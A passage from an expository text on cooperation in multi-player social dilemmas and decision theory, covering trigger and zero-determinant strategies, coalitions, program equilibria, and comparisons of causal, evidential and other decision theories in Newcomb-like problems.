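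The models also had to agree on terms, so each proposed a mediator or a contract and they chose one by approval voting. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval between 70 and 90 per cent of the time, and a single good proposal was often enough for everyone to cooperate. But the players did not always share the gains equally. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 over the four games, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56.

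## More than two players

Two players can punish or reward each other directly, but in the contribution game every act affects the whole group. Each of n players keeps or contributes one unit, and each contribution gives m to every player, including the contributor, so keeping the unit is better by 1 − m in any single round. An agent has a reason to contribute only if enough of the other players' contributions depend on its own, either because those players retaliate or because they are similar to it.

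### Two thresholds with the same value

Suppose that all players use grim trigger, and stop contributing forever once anyone has kept a unit. A player who always contributes gets nm in every round. A player who keeps its unit gets 1 + m(n − 1) once and 1 in each later round. Contributing is at least as good when

nm/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + m(n − 1) + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(n − 1)).

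A CDT agent that expects the others to use grim trigger contributes if δ is at least this high. In *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks*, Li, Wu and Su derive a more general condition for overlapping groups. Their condition reduces to this one for a single group with equal endowments.

Suppose an EDT agent plays a single round, and each of the others contributes with probability c if the agent does and d if it doesn't. Contributing is worth m + m(n − 1)c, and keeping is worth 1 + m(n − 1)d. The agent therefore contributes when the dependence Δ = c − d is at least (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)), the same number as before.

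The two thresholds agree because δ also measures a kind of dependence. Against grim-trigger players, an agent that always contributes and one that always keeps both receive the others' contributions in the first round. After that, only the contributor does. The first round has a weight of 1 − δ in the average payoff per round, and the later rounds, where the others' contributions depend on the agent's policy, have a combined weight of δ. In both cases the agent gives up 1 − m and gains m(n − 1) times the dependence.

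This holds only if a player loses the same amount by contributing however many others contribute. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) calls such games additive, and notes that one round in a group of n is equivalent to each player playing n − 1 separate two-player games. With n = 2 and m = 2/3, both thresholds are 1/2, as in the earlier sections. Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are not additive, since a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector. With these payoffs, the threshold for δ under grim trigger is 1/2, while the threshold for Δ is 3/7 if a match is equally likely whichever act the agent chooses.

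### Larger groups

Whether a larger group makes cooperation harder depends on what stays the same as the group grows. The table shows the threshold for δ or Δ in two cases.

| Players | Each player's return m stays at 0.4 | Total return mn stays at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.62 |

If m stays at 0.4, each new player adds another 0.4 to what the agent could lose, so in a large group even a slight dependence is enough. This is roughly the case for a radio broadcast, which serves any number of listeners equally well. If the total return stays at 1.6 instead, as with a pot of money that the players divide, each player gets less from each contribution as players are added. In a large group the contributor gives up nearly the whole unit, and the threshold rises towards 1/1.6, or 0.625.

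Studies of people and of equilibria find a similar difference. The model in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, which fits the paper's own experiments, predicts that contributions increase with group size if the return m is constant, but decrease with group size in a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed cost and benefit. Wolitzky (2012) finds in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring* that, in repeated games, larger groups can typically sustain more cooperation on pure public goods, even if players see only some of the others' actions.

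### Unequal players

The thresholds above assume that the agent stands in the same relation to everyone else. If the dependence differs between players, an EDT agent adds up the separate values and contributes when

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ₋₁ ≥ (1 − m)/m.

At m = 0.4 the sum must be at least 1.5. In a group of ten, one exact copy and eight unrelated strangers give a sum of 1, so the agent keeps its unit. Two copies and seven strangers give a sum of 2, so the agent and both copies contribute. If the strangers all keep their units, they get 2.2 each and the three contributors get 1.2 each, which is still more than the 1 each contributor would get if all three kept their units too.

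Differences in wealth also affect cooperation, because a rich player gives up more by contributing everything and the others have less to withhold from it. Suppose that one of four players holds 40 per cent of the group's total endowment and m is 0.4. Under Li and colleagues' condition, that player's threshold for δ is 1, compared with 0.5 if all four have equal endowments, so it will not contribute fully for any δ below 1.

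Unequal endowments are sometimes better, however. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two groups of three share two members, and each player divides its contribution among its groups. The two players in only one group are the most tempted to keep their endowments. Moving a little of their endowment to a player in both groups lowers the δ needed for full cooperation.

### Punishment that hurts contributors

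Grim trigger also punishes players who have done nothing wrong. With four players and m = 0.4, everyone gets 1.6 if all contribute. If one player stops, the other three still get 1.2 each if they keep contributing, but only 1 if they punish the free-rider by stopping too. Once they have all stopped, none of them gains by contributing again alone, because a lone contributor gets only 0.4. But all three would be better off if they could agree to keep contributing despite the free-rider, and a player who expects them to agree has little reason to fear the punishment.

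Some players can also cooperate without the rest. *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses* describes a modified grim trigger in which Q players cooperate for as long as at least Q − 1 others do, while everyone else always defects. In the contribution game this is an equilibrium if

δ ≥ (1 − m)/(m(Q − 1)).

At m = 0.4 and δ = 0.8, three contributors are enough in a group of any size above three. Each contributor gets 1.2 and each free-rider gets 2.2, so every player would prefer to be a free-rider. The equilibrium condition does not determine who has to contribute.

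### One mistake in a large group

Suppose each player who intends to contribute fails to do so 1 per cent of the time. With n players, the chance of a round without errors is 0.99ⁿ, which is 98 per cent for two players, 90 per cent for ten and 37 per cent for a hundred. Under grim trigger, the first error ends cooperation for good. In a group of ten, that error occurs after about ten rounds on average. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* describes this as a cascade of permanent retaliation and suggests this is why grim trigger did poorly in Axelrod's tournaments.

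Errors shorten the period in which a contributor can expect the others to contribute, so δ times the chance of an error-free round must reach the threshold that δ alone had to reach without errors. For ten players with m = 0.4, this raises the required δ only from 0.17 to 0.18, but errors reduce payoffs much more. At δ = 0.99, the players average 1.28 per round instead of 4. For a hundred players with a total return of 1.6, no δ is high enough to meet the threshold.

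A more tolerant trigger can help in some games. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) studies trigger strategies that tolerate a limited number of recorded defections, in a large population of long-lived members who rarely make errors. Suppose members meet in groups of four, full cooperation is worth 3 more to each than full defection, and a lone cooperator loses 1. The paper's theorem then implies that these strategies can keep up to 63 per cent of the population cooperating if defecting against three cooperators gains less than 0.37. In general, the gain from defecting on cooperators must be smaller than the loss from cooperating alone. In the linear contribution game both are 1 − m, so these strategies sustain no cooperation.

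### Proportional tit-for-tat

*Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) studies a milder way to retaliate, called *proportional tit-for-tat*. A player using it contributes with a probability equal to the share of the other players who contributed in the last round. If six of nine others contributed, the player contributes with probability 2/3. With only two players, this is ordinary tit-for-tat.

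If all the others use this policy, a player who keeps its unit once gains 1 − m. In the next round, each of the n − 1 others is less likely to contribute by 1/(n − 1), so the group loses one contribution on average. The others then respond to each other's lower contributions, and the loss shrinks by a factor of (n − 2)/(n − 1) in every further round. Contributing is therefore at least as good when

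δ ≥ (n − 1)(1 − m) / (n − 2 + m).

For ten players with m = 0.4, this is 0.64, almost four times the threshold for grim trigger. But the group usually recovers from a mistake. If all ten players use proportional tit-for-tat and one accidentally fails to contribute, the expected number of players who keep their units stays at one until everybody contributes or nobody does. Without further errors, the group therefore returns to full contribution with probability 0.9 and ends in full defection with probability 0.1.

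### Controlling payoffs in a group

Proportional tit-for-tat belongs to the *zero-determinant strategies*, which look back only one round and fix a linear relation between the player's own average payoff and the average payoff of the others. The extortion policy described earlier is another example. In Hilbe and colleagues' notation the relation is

others' average = s · own average + (1 − s) · l.

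Here l is the payoff that everyone gets if all use the same strategy, and s is how much the others' average payoff rises when the player's own rises by 1. The relation holds whatever the other players do.

For proportional tit-for-tat, s is 1, so the player gets as much as the others do on average. In any round, a player who contributes earns 1 less than a player who keeps its unit. Proportional tit-for-tat contributes with probability equal to the fraction of the others who contributed in the previous round, so in expectation its total contributions never differ from their average total by more than one unit. Over 100 rounds, the difference in average payoff per round is at most 0.01.

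Such a strategy controls an average, and individual players can still do better or worse than that average. Suppose m is 0.4 and a proportional tit-for-tat player is in a group with two players who always contribute and one who never does. The tit-for-tat player contributes two thirds of the time and gets 1.4 per round on average. The two contributors get 1.07 each and the free-rider gets 2.07, so the average for these three is also 1.4. If the free-rider contributed, everyone would get 1.6, so the free-rider has no reason to change. One player's fair strategy is therefore not enough to make contributing worthwhile for each of the others.

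An extortionate strategy sets l to the payoff from mutual defection and s below 1. The player's gain over mutual defection is then 1/s times the others' average gain, and this ratio is the *extortion factor*. A single player can make the factor arbitrarily large in the two-player dilemma, but in many larger groups it cannot. An alliance of players who all use the same strategy can enforce a larger factor than a single player can.

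| Group | δ for grim trigger | δ for proportional tit-for-tat | Largest extortion factor for one player | Allies needed for unlimited extortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 players, m = 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 players, m = 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 10 players, m = 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 3.3 | 4 |

*Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* likewise finds that one player's control weakens as the group grows or the total return rises. Another kind of zero-determinant strategy, an *equalizer*, fixes the others' average payoff regardless of the player's own payoff. With a total return of 1.6, a single player can do this only in groups of five or fewer.

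Extortion may also be a poor way to earn a high payoff. Hilbe and colleagues simulated seven-player groups in which an alliance faced outsiders with random memory-one strategies. Extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over the outsiders. But once an alliance was large enough, its members earned the most with a generous strategy, under which they bore more than their share of any loss when cooperation fell short. Fair and extortionate allies retaliate against outsiders, which also lowers the other allies' payoffs.

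With discounting, a player can enforce fewer relations. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, show that a player in the two-player dilemma can still enforce some extortionate and generous relations between expected payoffs if the discount factor is high enough. But the player can force equal payoffs only if the horizon is infinite. For groups, *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) derives minimum discount factors that depend on the group's size and the game's payoffs. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) points out that even without discounting, earlier proofs assumed that long-run averages converge. An opponent can prevent this by alternating between ever longer periods of cooperation and defection.

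### Coalitions among haggling agents

Infra-Bayesian agents that haggle start with high demands and lower them as the other players' moves refute their hypotheses. In a group, some agents may reach compatible demands before the rest. They can then form a coalition if they have a joint policy that guarantees each member its demand whatever the outsiders do. After that, the outsiders can keep only hypotheses that fit the coalition's behaviour, and they may form further coalitions under the same condition.

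Three players divide a cake, and each names one of the others as a partner. If two name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If no two do, all three get 1/3. Every player begins by demanding 5/12, and they keep trying until two of them happen to choose each other and stay together. Before anyone knows who will be left out, each player has a 2/3 chance of getting 5/12, for an expected share of 5/18. This is less than the 1/3 they could all get by naming partners in a circle. The final division is still Pareto-efficient, because any change that helps the excluded player hurts one of the others.

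In a second example even the final outcome is inefficient. Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3.

| Requests by Alice, Bob and Charlie | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 2, 2, anything | 2, 2, 0 |
| Anything else | 0, 0, 0 |

All three start by asking for 3 and get nothing. If they lower their demands at a similar rate, they next ask for 2. Alice and Bob now get what they ask for, whatever Charlie does, so they stop there. The outcome is (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) would be better for everyone. They would have reached it if Charlie had asked for 1 while Alice and Bob were still asking for 3.

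The contribution game allows both full and partial coalitions. With four players and m = 0.4, all four can settle on contributing once their demands have fallen to 1.6. If one player keeps demanding 2.2, the other three may lower their demands to 1.2, which they can guarantee themselves by contributing. The fourth player then gets 2.2. As with two players, the argument that haggling leads to such outcomes is informal. Every two-player game has at least one efficient haggling equilibrium, but it is not known whether every larger game does.

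### Several unknown opponents

In a single round of the contribution game, a CDT agent that uses maximin keeps its unit, just as it defects against one opponent. A maximin agent that reasons evidentially chooses according to whether the other players can all do what is worst for it at the same time.

Suppose that there are four players, m is 0.4, and the agent knows only that each other player's act matches its own with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. If all three probabilities can be at the same end of the range, the worst-case expected payoff is 1 for contributing and 1.12 for keeping, so the agent keeps its unit. Now suppose the range for each player is the same, but the agent also knows that the average of the three probabilities is between 0.7 and 0.85. The worst case becomes 1.24 for contributing and 1.18 for keeping, so the agent contributes.

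In this game only the expected number of contributions matters, so if the agent knows each other player's probability of contributing, correlation between their acts makes no difference. Correlation matters a great deal in a project that fails unless everybody contributes. Suppose that each of nine others contributes with probability 0.9. If they act independently, all nine contribute 39 per cent of the time. If the agent knows nothing about how their acts are correlated, the chance that all nine contribute could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. A maximin agent would then contribute 1 only if success were worth at least 10 to it. If it knew that the others acted independently, the threshold would be about 2.6. No act is dominant here, so correlation matters to CDT agents too.

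Caution can also favour contributing. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which players pay to prevent a loss. A maximin model predicts that they will contribute more when the probabilities are unknown. The experiment involved a representative sample of 1,500 people from the Spanish population, in groups of five. Each person had 5 euros in a safe that a thief might empty. The group could make theft much less likely if its total contributions reached a threshold, which was either 5 or 10 euros. Some participants knew the exact chance of theft, while others knew only a bound on it. Some knew that the two thresholds were equally likely, while others were told nothing about their probabilities.

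Not knowing the probabilities had no effect on average contributions, and the sample was large enough to estimate this precisely. Risk-averse people contributed less overall and expected others to contribute little, but they contributed somewhat more when they lacked exact probabilities. People who did well on a test of careful reasoning responded no differently from the rest, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that many people have only a vague sense of a probability even when they are told the exact number. The instructions also never drew attention to the missing information, which may have weakened any effect.

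That experiment concerned uncertainty about the environment, but Brañas-Garza and colleagues also review research on uncertainty about what other players will do. In public-good games where a player wants to give more when others give less, this uncertainty tends to raise contributions, because it makes players put more weight on the possibility that others will give little. In the linear contribution game, a player's best act doesn't depend on how much the others give, so a CDT agent would not respond to such uncertainty.

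### Programs with several opponents

Tennenholtz's result for programs that read each other holds for any number of players, but it relies on programs that recognize exact copies of themselves. FairBot also extends to groups if each of n programs contributes when it can prove that all the others will. The earlier argument from Löb's theorem then applies to the statement "everyone contributes", so all n programs contribute. But a single program that always defects makes the rest defect too.

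Simulation is harder to extend. The simplest two-player program cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent. With three players, a program that simulates both opponents starts two simulations, each of which may start two more. At ε = 0.1, the number of simulations grows on average by a factor of 1.8 at each level, and the process has at most an 11 per cent chance of finishing.

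Cooper and colleagues show that simulating one randomly chosen opponent is enough for cooperation in some games. In their three-player dilemma, each cooperator gives everyone 1 and each defector keeps 2 for itself, which amounts to m = 0.5. If each program copies a randomly chosen opponent, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3. This copying rule is proportional tit-for-tat within a single round. Its threshold formula gives δ ≥ 2/3 for three players with m = 0.5, which matches the limit on ε because 1 − ε again takes the place of δ.

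Copying a random opponent fails if a program has to know who defected first. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, the second and third players can each give everyone 3 or keep 8. The first player can only take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If the first player's program simulates the second player and sees it defect, the program may punish the wrong player, because the second player may just be punishing the third.

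Cooper and colleagues' programs that simulate a series of earlier rounds avoid this mistake because they can detect who defected first. With shared random numbers, they can reach any outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff, with any number of players. Kovarik and colleagues knew of no such folk theorem for robust programs with more than two players, and this result supplies one when random numbers are shared. The number of simulations could grow exponentially, but only n of them are distinct at each level, so a program that stores its results can finish in a reasonable time.

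Without shared random numbers, the theorem still holds for games, such as the contribution game, in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act. The theorem fails in some games where the punishers have to act together. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates can share 30 gold pieces equally. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of them hire lawyers, and then everyone gets 9. If the other two run separate simulations, one may see a defection that the other misses, and one lawyer is not enough. A pirate can then defect three quarters of the time and average more than 10.6 gold pieces instead of 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

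### Bargaining without communication

At a fixed return m, the evidential threshold falls towards zero as the number of players grows. Some philosophers and researchers apply evidential reasoning to agents across the whole universe. If the universe is vast, it may contain many agents who reason much as humans do but are too far away for any contact. An agent that takes their values into account gains evidence that they are doing the same for its own. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem, because the agents want different things and have to settle on the same compromise without communicating.

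In Treutlein's model, each of n players has a type, which covers its values and its opportunities. Let u(t′, t) be the value that a player of type t′ produces for type t. A player of type t then has an expected utility of

u(t, t) + (n − 1) · Σ P(t′ | t) · u(t′, t),

where the sum runs over all types and P(t′ | t) is the probability the player gives to another player being of type t′. If n is very large, what the player produces for itself hardly matters. What counts is how its policy compares with the alternatives if all players of its type follow it and the other types respond with their part of the compromise.

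Suppose there are two types of player, each player has one unit of resources, and spending x on a type's values produces √x for that type. Returns diminish, so both types can gain if everyone spends a little on the other type's values. How much they gain depends on how common each thinks the other type is.

| Probability that another player is of the other type | Best share to spend on the other type | Gain over spending everything on one's own type |
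|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When the other type is rare, it contributes little, and it makes sense to spend less on it in return. The gain from cooperating therefore falls roughly with the square of that type's probability. Treutlein finds that the gain falls more slowly with logarithmic returns, which diminish faster.

Treutlein extends Spohn's dependency equilibria to this model and proves that any outcome better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. As with the folk theorem, many outcomes qualify, so equilibrium alone doesn't determine the compromise. Treutlein suggests the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a compromise. It follows from a few plausible axioms, so agents who cannot communicate might all arrive at it. A simpler rule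 rescales everyone's utilities to a common range and maximizes their sum, but it can leave some players worse off than they would be without a compromise.

The bargaining solution requires a *disagreement point*, the outcome if the players don't compromise, and it is unclear what that should be when nobody actually bargains. One candidate is the ordinary equilibrium, in which each player serves only its own values. Another is the outcome of a game in which players choose threats to improve their bargaining positions. Treutlein shows that using threats can leave some players worse off than in the ordinary equilibrium.

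Subgroups may also have reason to leave a compromise, as they may among haggling agents. A compromise is in the *core* if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving it. The Nash bargaining solution is sometimes outside the core. Treutlein proves that if payoffs add up across players, some compromise is always in the core, provided that a subgroup considering leaving expects the remaining players to choose, from the responses that are efficient for themselves, the one that is worst for the subgroup. If the subgroup instead expects them to go back to serving only their own values, the core can be empty. Two players may then do better by cooperating with each other in a way that harms a third, and no compromise that improves on the ordinary equilibrium for everyone is stable.

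## When agents with different decision theories meet

Agents with different decision theories will often interact. One may earn more than another against some opponents and less against others, so a claim that a theory "does at least as well" as its rivals needs a standard of comparison.

### Three standards

There are at least three ways to compare two agents.

- *Opponent by opponent*: one agent does at least as well as another if it earns at least as much against every opponent, taken singly.
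- *Worst case*: it does at least as well if its lowest payoff against any opponent in some class is no lower than the other agent's lowest payoff.
- *Population average*: it does at least as well if it earns at least as much on average against opponents from a given population.

These standards can disagree even about simple policies. The table gives expected totals in the repeated game at δ = 0.8.

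| | Against always defect | Against grim trigger | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Grim trigger | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Grim trigger does at least as well as unconditional cooperation against every opponent, in the worst case, and on average. Grim trigger and permanent defection each do better than the other against some opponents. Permanent defection has the higher worst-case payoff, 5 compared with 4, and the higher average payoff in a population with equal numbers of all three strategies, 9 compared with 8. But if half the population always defects and the other half uses grim trigger, grim trigger averages 7 and permanent defection averages 6.

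### Opponents that respond only to moves

A causal agent with correct beliefs can expect to do at least as well as any other agent against each opponent whose behaviour depends only on the moves it sees. Against such an opponent, an agent's expected payoff depends only on the policy it follows, whatever decision theory led it to that policy. A causal agent that knows the opponent's policy can calculate the expected payoff of each policy available to it and choose the best. Every other agent chooses from the same policies, so none can expect more.

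The agent must also remember its own moves, unlike the driver at the motorway exits. Its beliefs must also be correct, which is a more demanding condition. The learner that opened with defection calculated correctly but lost 4.44 when its opponent turned out to use grim trigger. An agent that doesn't know its opponent may have to settle for a worst-case guarantee, such as the one in Proposition 1 for a very patient haggling agent.

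### Opponents that respond to how an agent decides

The argument fails if the opponent's move depends on something about the agent besides its moves. Against an exact copy of itself, a causal agent gets 1, even though it knows what the copy will do, while an evidential agent gets 2. Learning agents can have the same problem when payoffs depend on their policy, because testing single acts may lead them to defect where steady cooperation would earn more.

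No decision theory does best against every opponent that can base its move on the other agent's theory. For any theory T, someone could build an opponent that defects against agents using T and cooperates with everyone else. In a single round against this opponent, an agent using T gets at most 1, while any other agent gets at least 2.

An opponent that treats agents worse for following theory T gives little reason to reject T. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a dinner where causal decision theorists choose from a five-star menu and evidential decision theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but nobody would conclude that their theory is right. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) therefore excludes problems in which rewards depend on which theory an agent follows. He compares them to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the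 patients who take the real drug. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he allows problems in which rewards depend on predicted acts, such as Newcomb's problem and the dilemma between copies.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In Newcomb's problem, everyone can foresee that evidential agents will usually leave with a million dollars and causal agents with a thousand. Defenders of EDT therefore ask causal theorists why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich. Ahmed and Price, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), call this the best-known argument for EDT. The argument applies equally when copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma, since evidential pairs earn twice as much as causal ones.

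Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered that causal agents never had a choice about the million, because the box was already empty when they chose. Leaving the thousand would have left them with nothing. He didn't expect this answer to persuade his opponents, and he called the dispute a standoff.

Wells develops the answer in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a variant in which an observer puts the million in the box for people with blue eyes. Blue takes only that box and Green takes both. Blue gets rich, but only because of eye color, and gives up the $1,000 in the other box every time. Wells thinks evidential agents in Newcomb's problem are in Blue's position. If the predictor uses a brain scan, they do well because they have the kind of brain the predictor rewards. On this view, comparing earnings is fair only between agents that had the same opportunities. An evidential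 agent facing its copy meets a cooperator, while a causal agent facing its copy meets a defector, so their opportunities differ.

The comparison with eye colour is not quite neutral. In Wells's variant, people who know their own eye colour learn nothing about the box from their choice, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, however, the choice is evidence about the box, so an evidential decision theorist can refuse to treat the prediction as a mere circumstance, like eye colour. The two sides disagree about what a fair comparison should hold constant, which is close to their original disagreement.

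Greene describes the choice as one between two experiments. If an experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies the agent's decision theory before the prediction, the prediction changes too, and theories that recommend taking one box do better. Greene favours the second experiment for judging rationality because he finds it odd for rationality to handicap an agent with accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation. Evidential agents also end up poor when both boxes are transparent, so this does not vindicate EDT.

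### Problems in which evidential agents earn less

Lewis proved that a predictor cannot openly reward whatever act EDT considers irrational. His proof carries over to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an accurate predictor would try to do this by announcing that it will cooperate only if it expects that act.

- If that act is cooperation, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, so cooperation is evidentially rational after all.
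- If it is defection, defecting is worth 3 and cooperating 0, so defection is rational after all.
- If neither act is irrational, the predictor always defects. Cooperating is then worth 0 and defecting 1, which makes cooperation irrational.

An opponent that responds only to its prediction of an agent's act can't openly punish the agent for following EDT in a single choice, because once the reward is announced, EDT recommends the rewarded act.

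Problems with several stages are different. In one that Wells describes, a fair coin has determined whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free is clearly better and gains $1,000 on average. A perfect predictor also controls a light. It turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and the agent will take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and the agent will pay. Otherwise it tosses a coin to decide.

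If an evidential agent sees that the light is on, it takes paying to be a sure sign of the cheque, for a net gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one-third chance of the bill, for an average gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, the agent expects to lose $3,667 by paying and $4,000 by not paying. So it pays either way, and loses $2,000 on average. If it can foresee this, it will give up $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then take the box for free, for an average overall loss of $1,000. A causal agent looks at the light, ignores it and gains $1,000. The coin gave both agents the same opportunities, so Wells concludes that this time the difference in earnings counts against evidential decision theory.

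Arif Ahmed disputes this in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He argues that the two agents are not in the same situation when they decide whether to look, because each expects to use its own theory afterwards. Weatherson replies in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) that the original argument would fail for the same reason, because the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about their situation. One expects a full box and the other an empty one.

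Weatherson also offers a case that avoids the objection. A fair coin lands, and only the agent sees it. The agent announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon then guesses how the coin landed. The demon has correctly predicted the agent's whole plan, and it tosses a coin of its own if the announcement tells it nothing. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
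| Heads, agent announces Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, agent announces Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, agent announces Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, agent announces Down | 44 | 0 |

Every agent announces Up on heads. On tails, an evidential agent expects 44 from announcing Down, because the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails. It expects only 34 from announcing Up, because the demon will have foreseen that the agent always announces Up and will have to guess without knowing how the coin landed. So it announces Down. But then announcing Up reveals heads, so the agent gets only 40 on heads and averages 42 overall, compared with 127 for an agent that always announces Up.

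Some causal agents would do this. Causal decision theorists disagree about cases where neither act is better under both predictions, and some agree with EDT here. Others, including the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, add up each act's payoffs across the two possible predictions. On tails, the totals are 74 for Up and 66 for Down. An FDT agent also averages 127, because it compares whole plans.

Weatherson concludes that earnings in one problem prove little, because for almost any two theories there are problems that favour each. He therefore does not claim that Gallow's theory is better. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, evidential agents would earn more, although that payoff is irrelevant on tails, the only case in which the two theories recommend different acts. Greene likewise suspects that no theory does best in every fair problem.

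### Every pairing in a single round

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, much depends on whether agents can recognize each other's type. Consider a causal agent, an evidential agent, and a maximin agent that also reasons evidentially. (A maximin agent that reasons causally always defects, so its payoffs are the causal agent's.)

When agents can recognize each other, each sees the other's type before it moves. It knows that another agent of its own type will make the same choice, and it treats the move of any other type as unrelated to its own.

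An agent that can't recognize its opponents has to make the same move against everyone. Altair points out in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* that the standard description of the dilemma gives a player almost no information about the opponent, so an evidential agent can't decide until it has probabilities for what the two have in common. Suppose the evidential agent puts the matching probability p at 0.8, above its threshold of 3/4, while the maximin agent knows only that p is between 0.6 and 0.85. The evidential agent then cooperates and the maximin agent defects. The table gives the payoffs to the agent named in each row.

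| | Against causal | Against evidential | Against maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, with recognition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evidential, with recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximin, with recognition | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Causal, without recognition | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Evidential, without recognition | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximin, without recognition | 1 | 3 | 1 |

When agents can recognize each other's type, the evidential agent does at least as well as the causal agent against every opponent. In a population with equal numbers of each type, the evidential and maximin agents have an average payoff of 1.33, compared with 1 for the causal agent.

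When agents cannot recognize each other, an opponent's move no longer depends on whom it meets, and the causal agent does at least as well as any other against each opponent. In the same population, the causal and maximin agents now average 1.67 and the evidential agent 0.67. But two evidential agents who meet still earn 2 each, and two causal agents earn only 1 each. Defenders of CDT compare what different agents would earn against the same opponent, while defenders of EDT compare what each agent earns against another of the same type.

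The maximin agent's results depend on its range for p. If the range were 0.6 to 0.95, it would cooperate without recognition and get the same payoffs as the evidential agent. Each would then get 2 when they met.

### What repetition changes

If the game is repeated with δ of at least 1/2, all these differences can disappear. If all three types use grim trigger and expect the others to do so, every pair gets 2 a round, whether or not the agents recognize each other, because all three types take retaliation into account.

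The differences return if the causal agent thinks its opponent is too unlikely to use grim trigger. At δ = 0.8, it then defects from the start. If its opponent is an evidential agent that does use grim trigger, the causal agent averages 1.4 a round and the evidential agent 0.8. This gap is still smaller than in a single round, where they get 3 and 0.

Two causal copies that expect permanent defection will keep defecting at any δ, but two evidential copies can both switch to cooperation if each regards its own cooperation as a sign of the other's. Evidential copies also keep their advantage when δ is below 1/2 or the last round is known, because their cooperation doesn't depend on retaliation. A maximin agent that is unsure of δ may defect even when the true δ is high enough for cooperation.

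### Recognition and assortment in a population

Suppose that a large population plays single rounds in random pairs. A share x consists of cooperators, and the rest always defect. If the cooperators recognize their own kind and defect against everyone else, then

- a cooperator earns 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x;
- a defector earns 1.

The cooperators never earn less than the defectors, and they earn more as soon as there are any other cooperators to meet. If they can't recognize their own kind and cooperate with everyone,

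- a cooperator earns 2x;
- a defector earns 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x.

Cooperators now earn 1 less than defectors, however common they are. Evidential agents can end up in this position even when their beliefs are correct. Suppose a share x of the population is evidential and the rest are causal agents, who defect. An evidential agent expects the other evidential agents to choose as it does, so it expects to earn 2x by cooperating and 1 by defecting. It therefore cooperates when x is at least 1/2. At x = 0.6 it earns 1.2, while causal agents earn 2.2. If higher earners become more common over time, the causal agents spread until less than half the population is evidential. From then on everyone defects and earns 1.

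Cooperators can do without recognition if they meet each other more often than chance would bring them together. Suppose that each player meets its own kind with an extra probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)x. So

- a cooperator earns 2r + 2(1 − r)x;
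- a defector earns 1 + 2(1 − r)x.

Cooperators earn 2r − 1 more than defectors, so they do at least as well when r is at least 1/2, whatever their share x of the population. At r = 0.6 and x = 0.1, for example, cooperators earn 1.28 and defectors 1.08. A cooperator's probability of facing cooperation is higher than a defector's by r, so this is the same as the evidential threshold for Δ. Here, however, it concerns which type spreads, not how agents reason.

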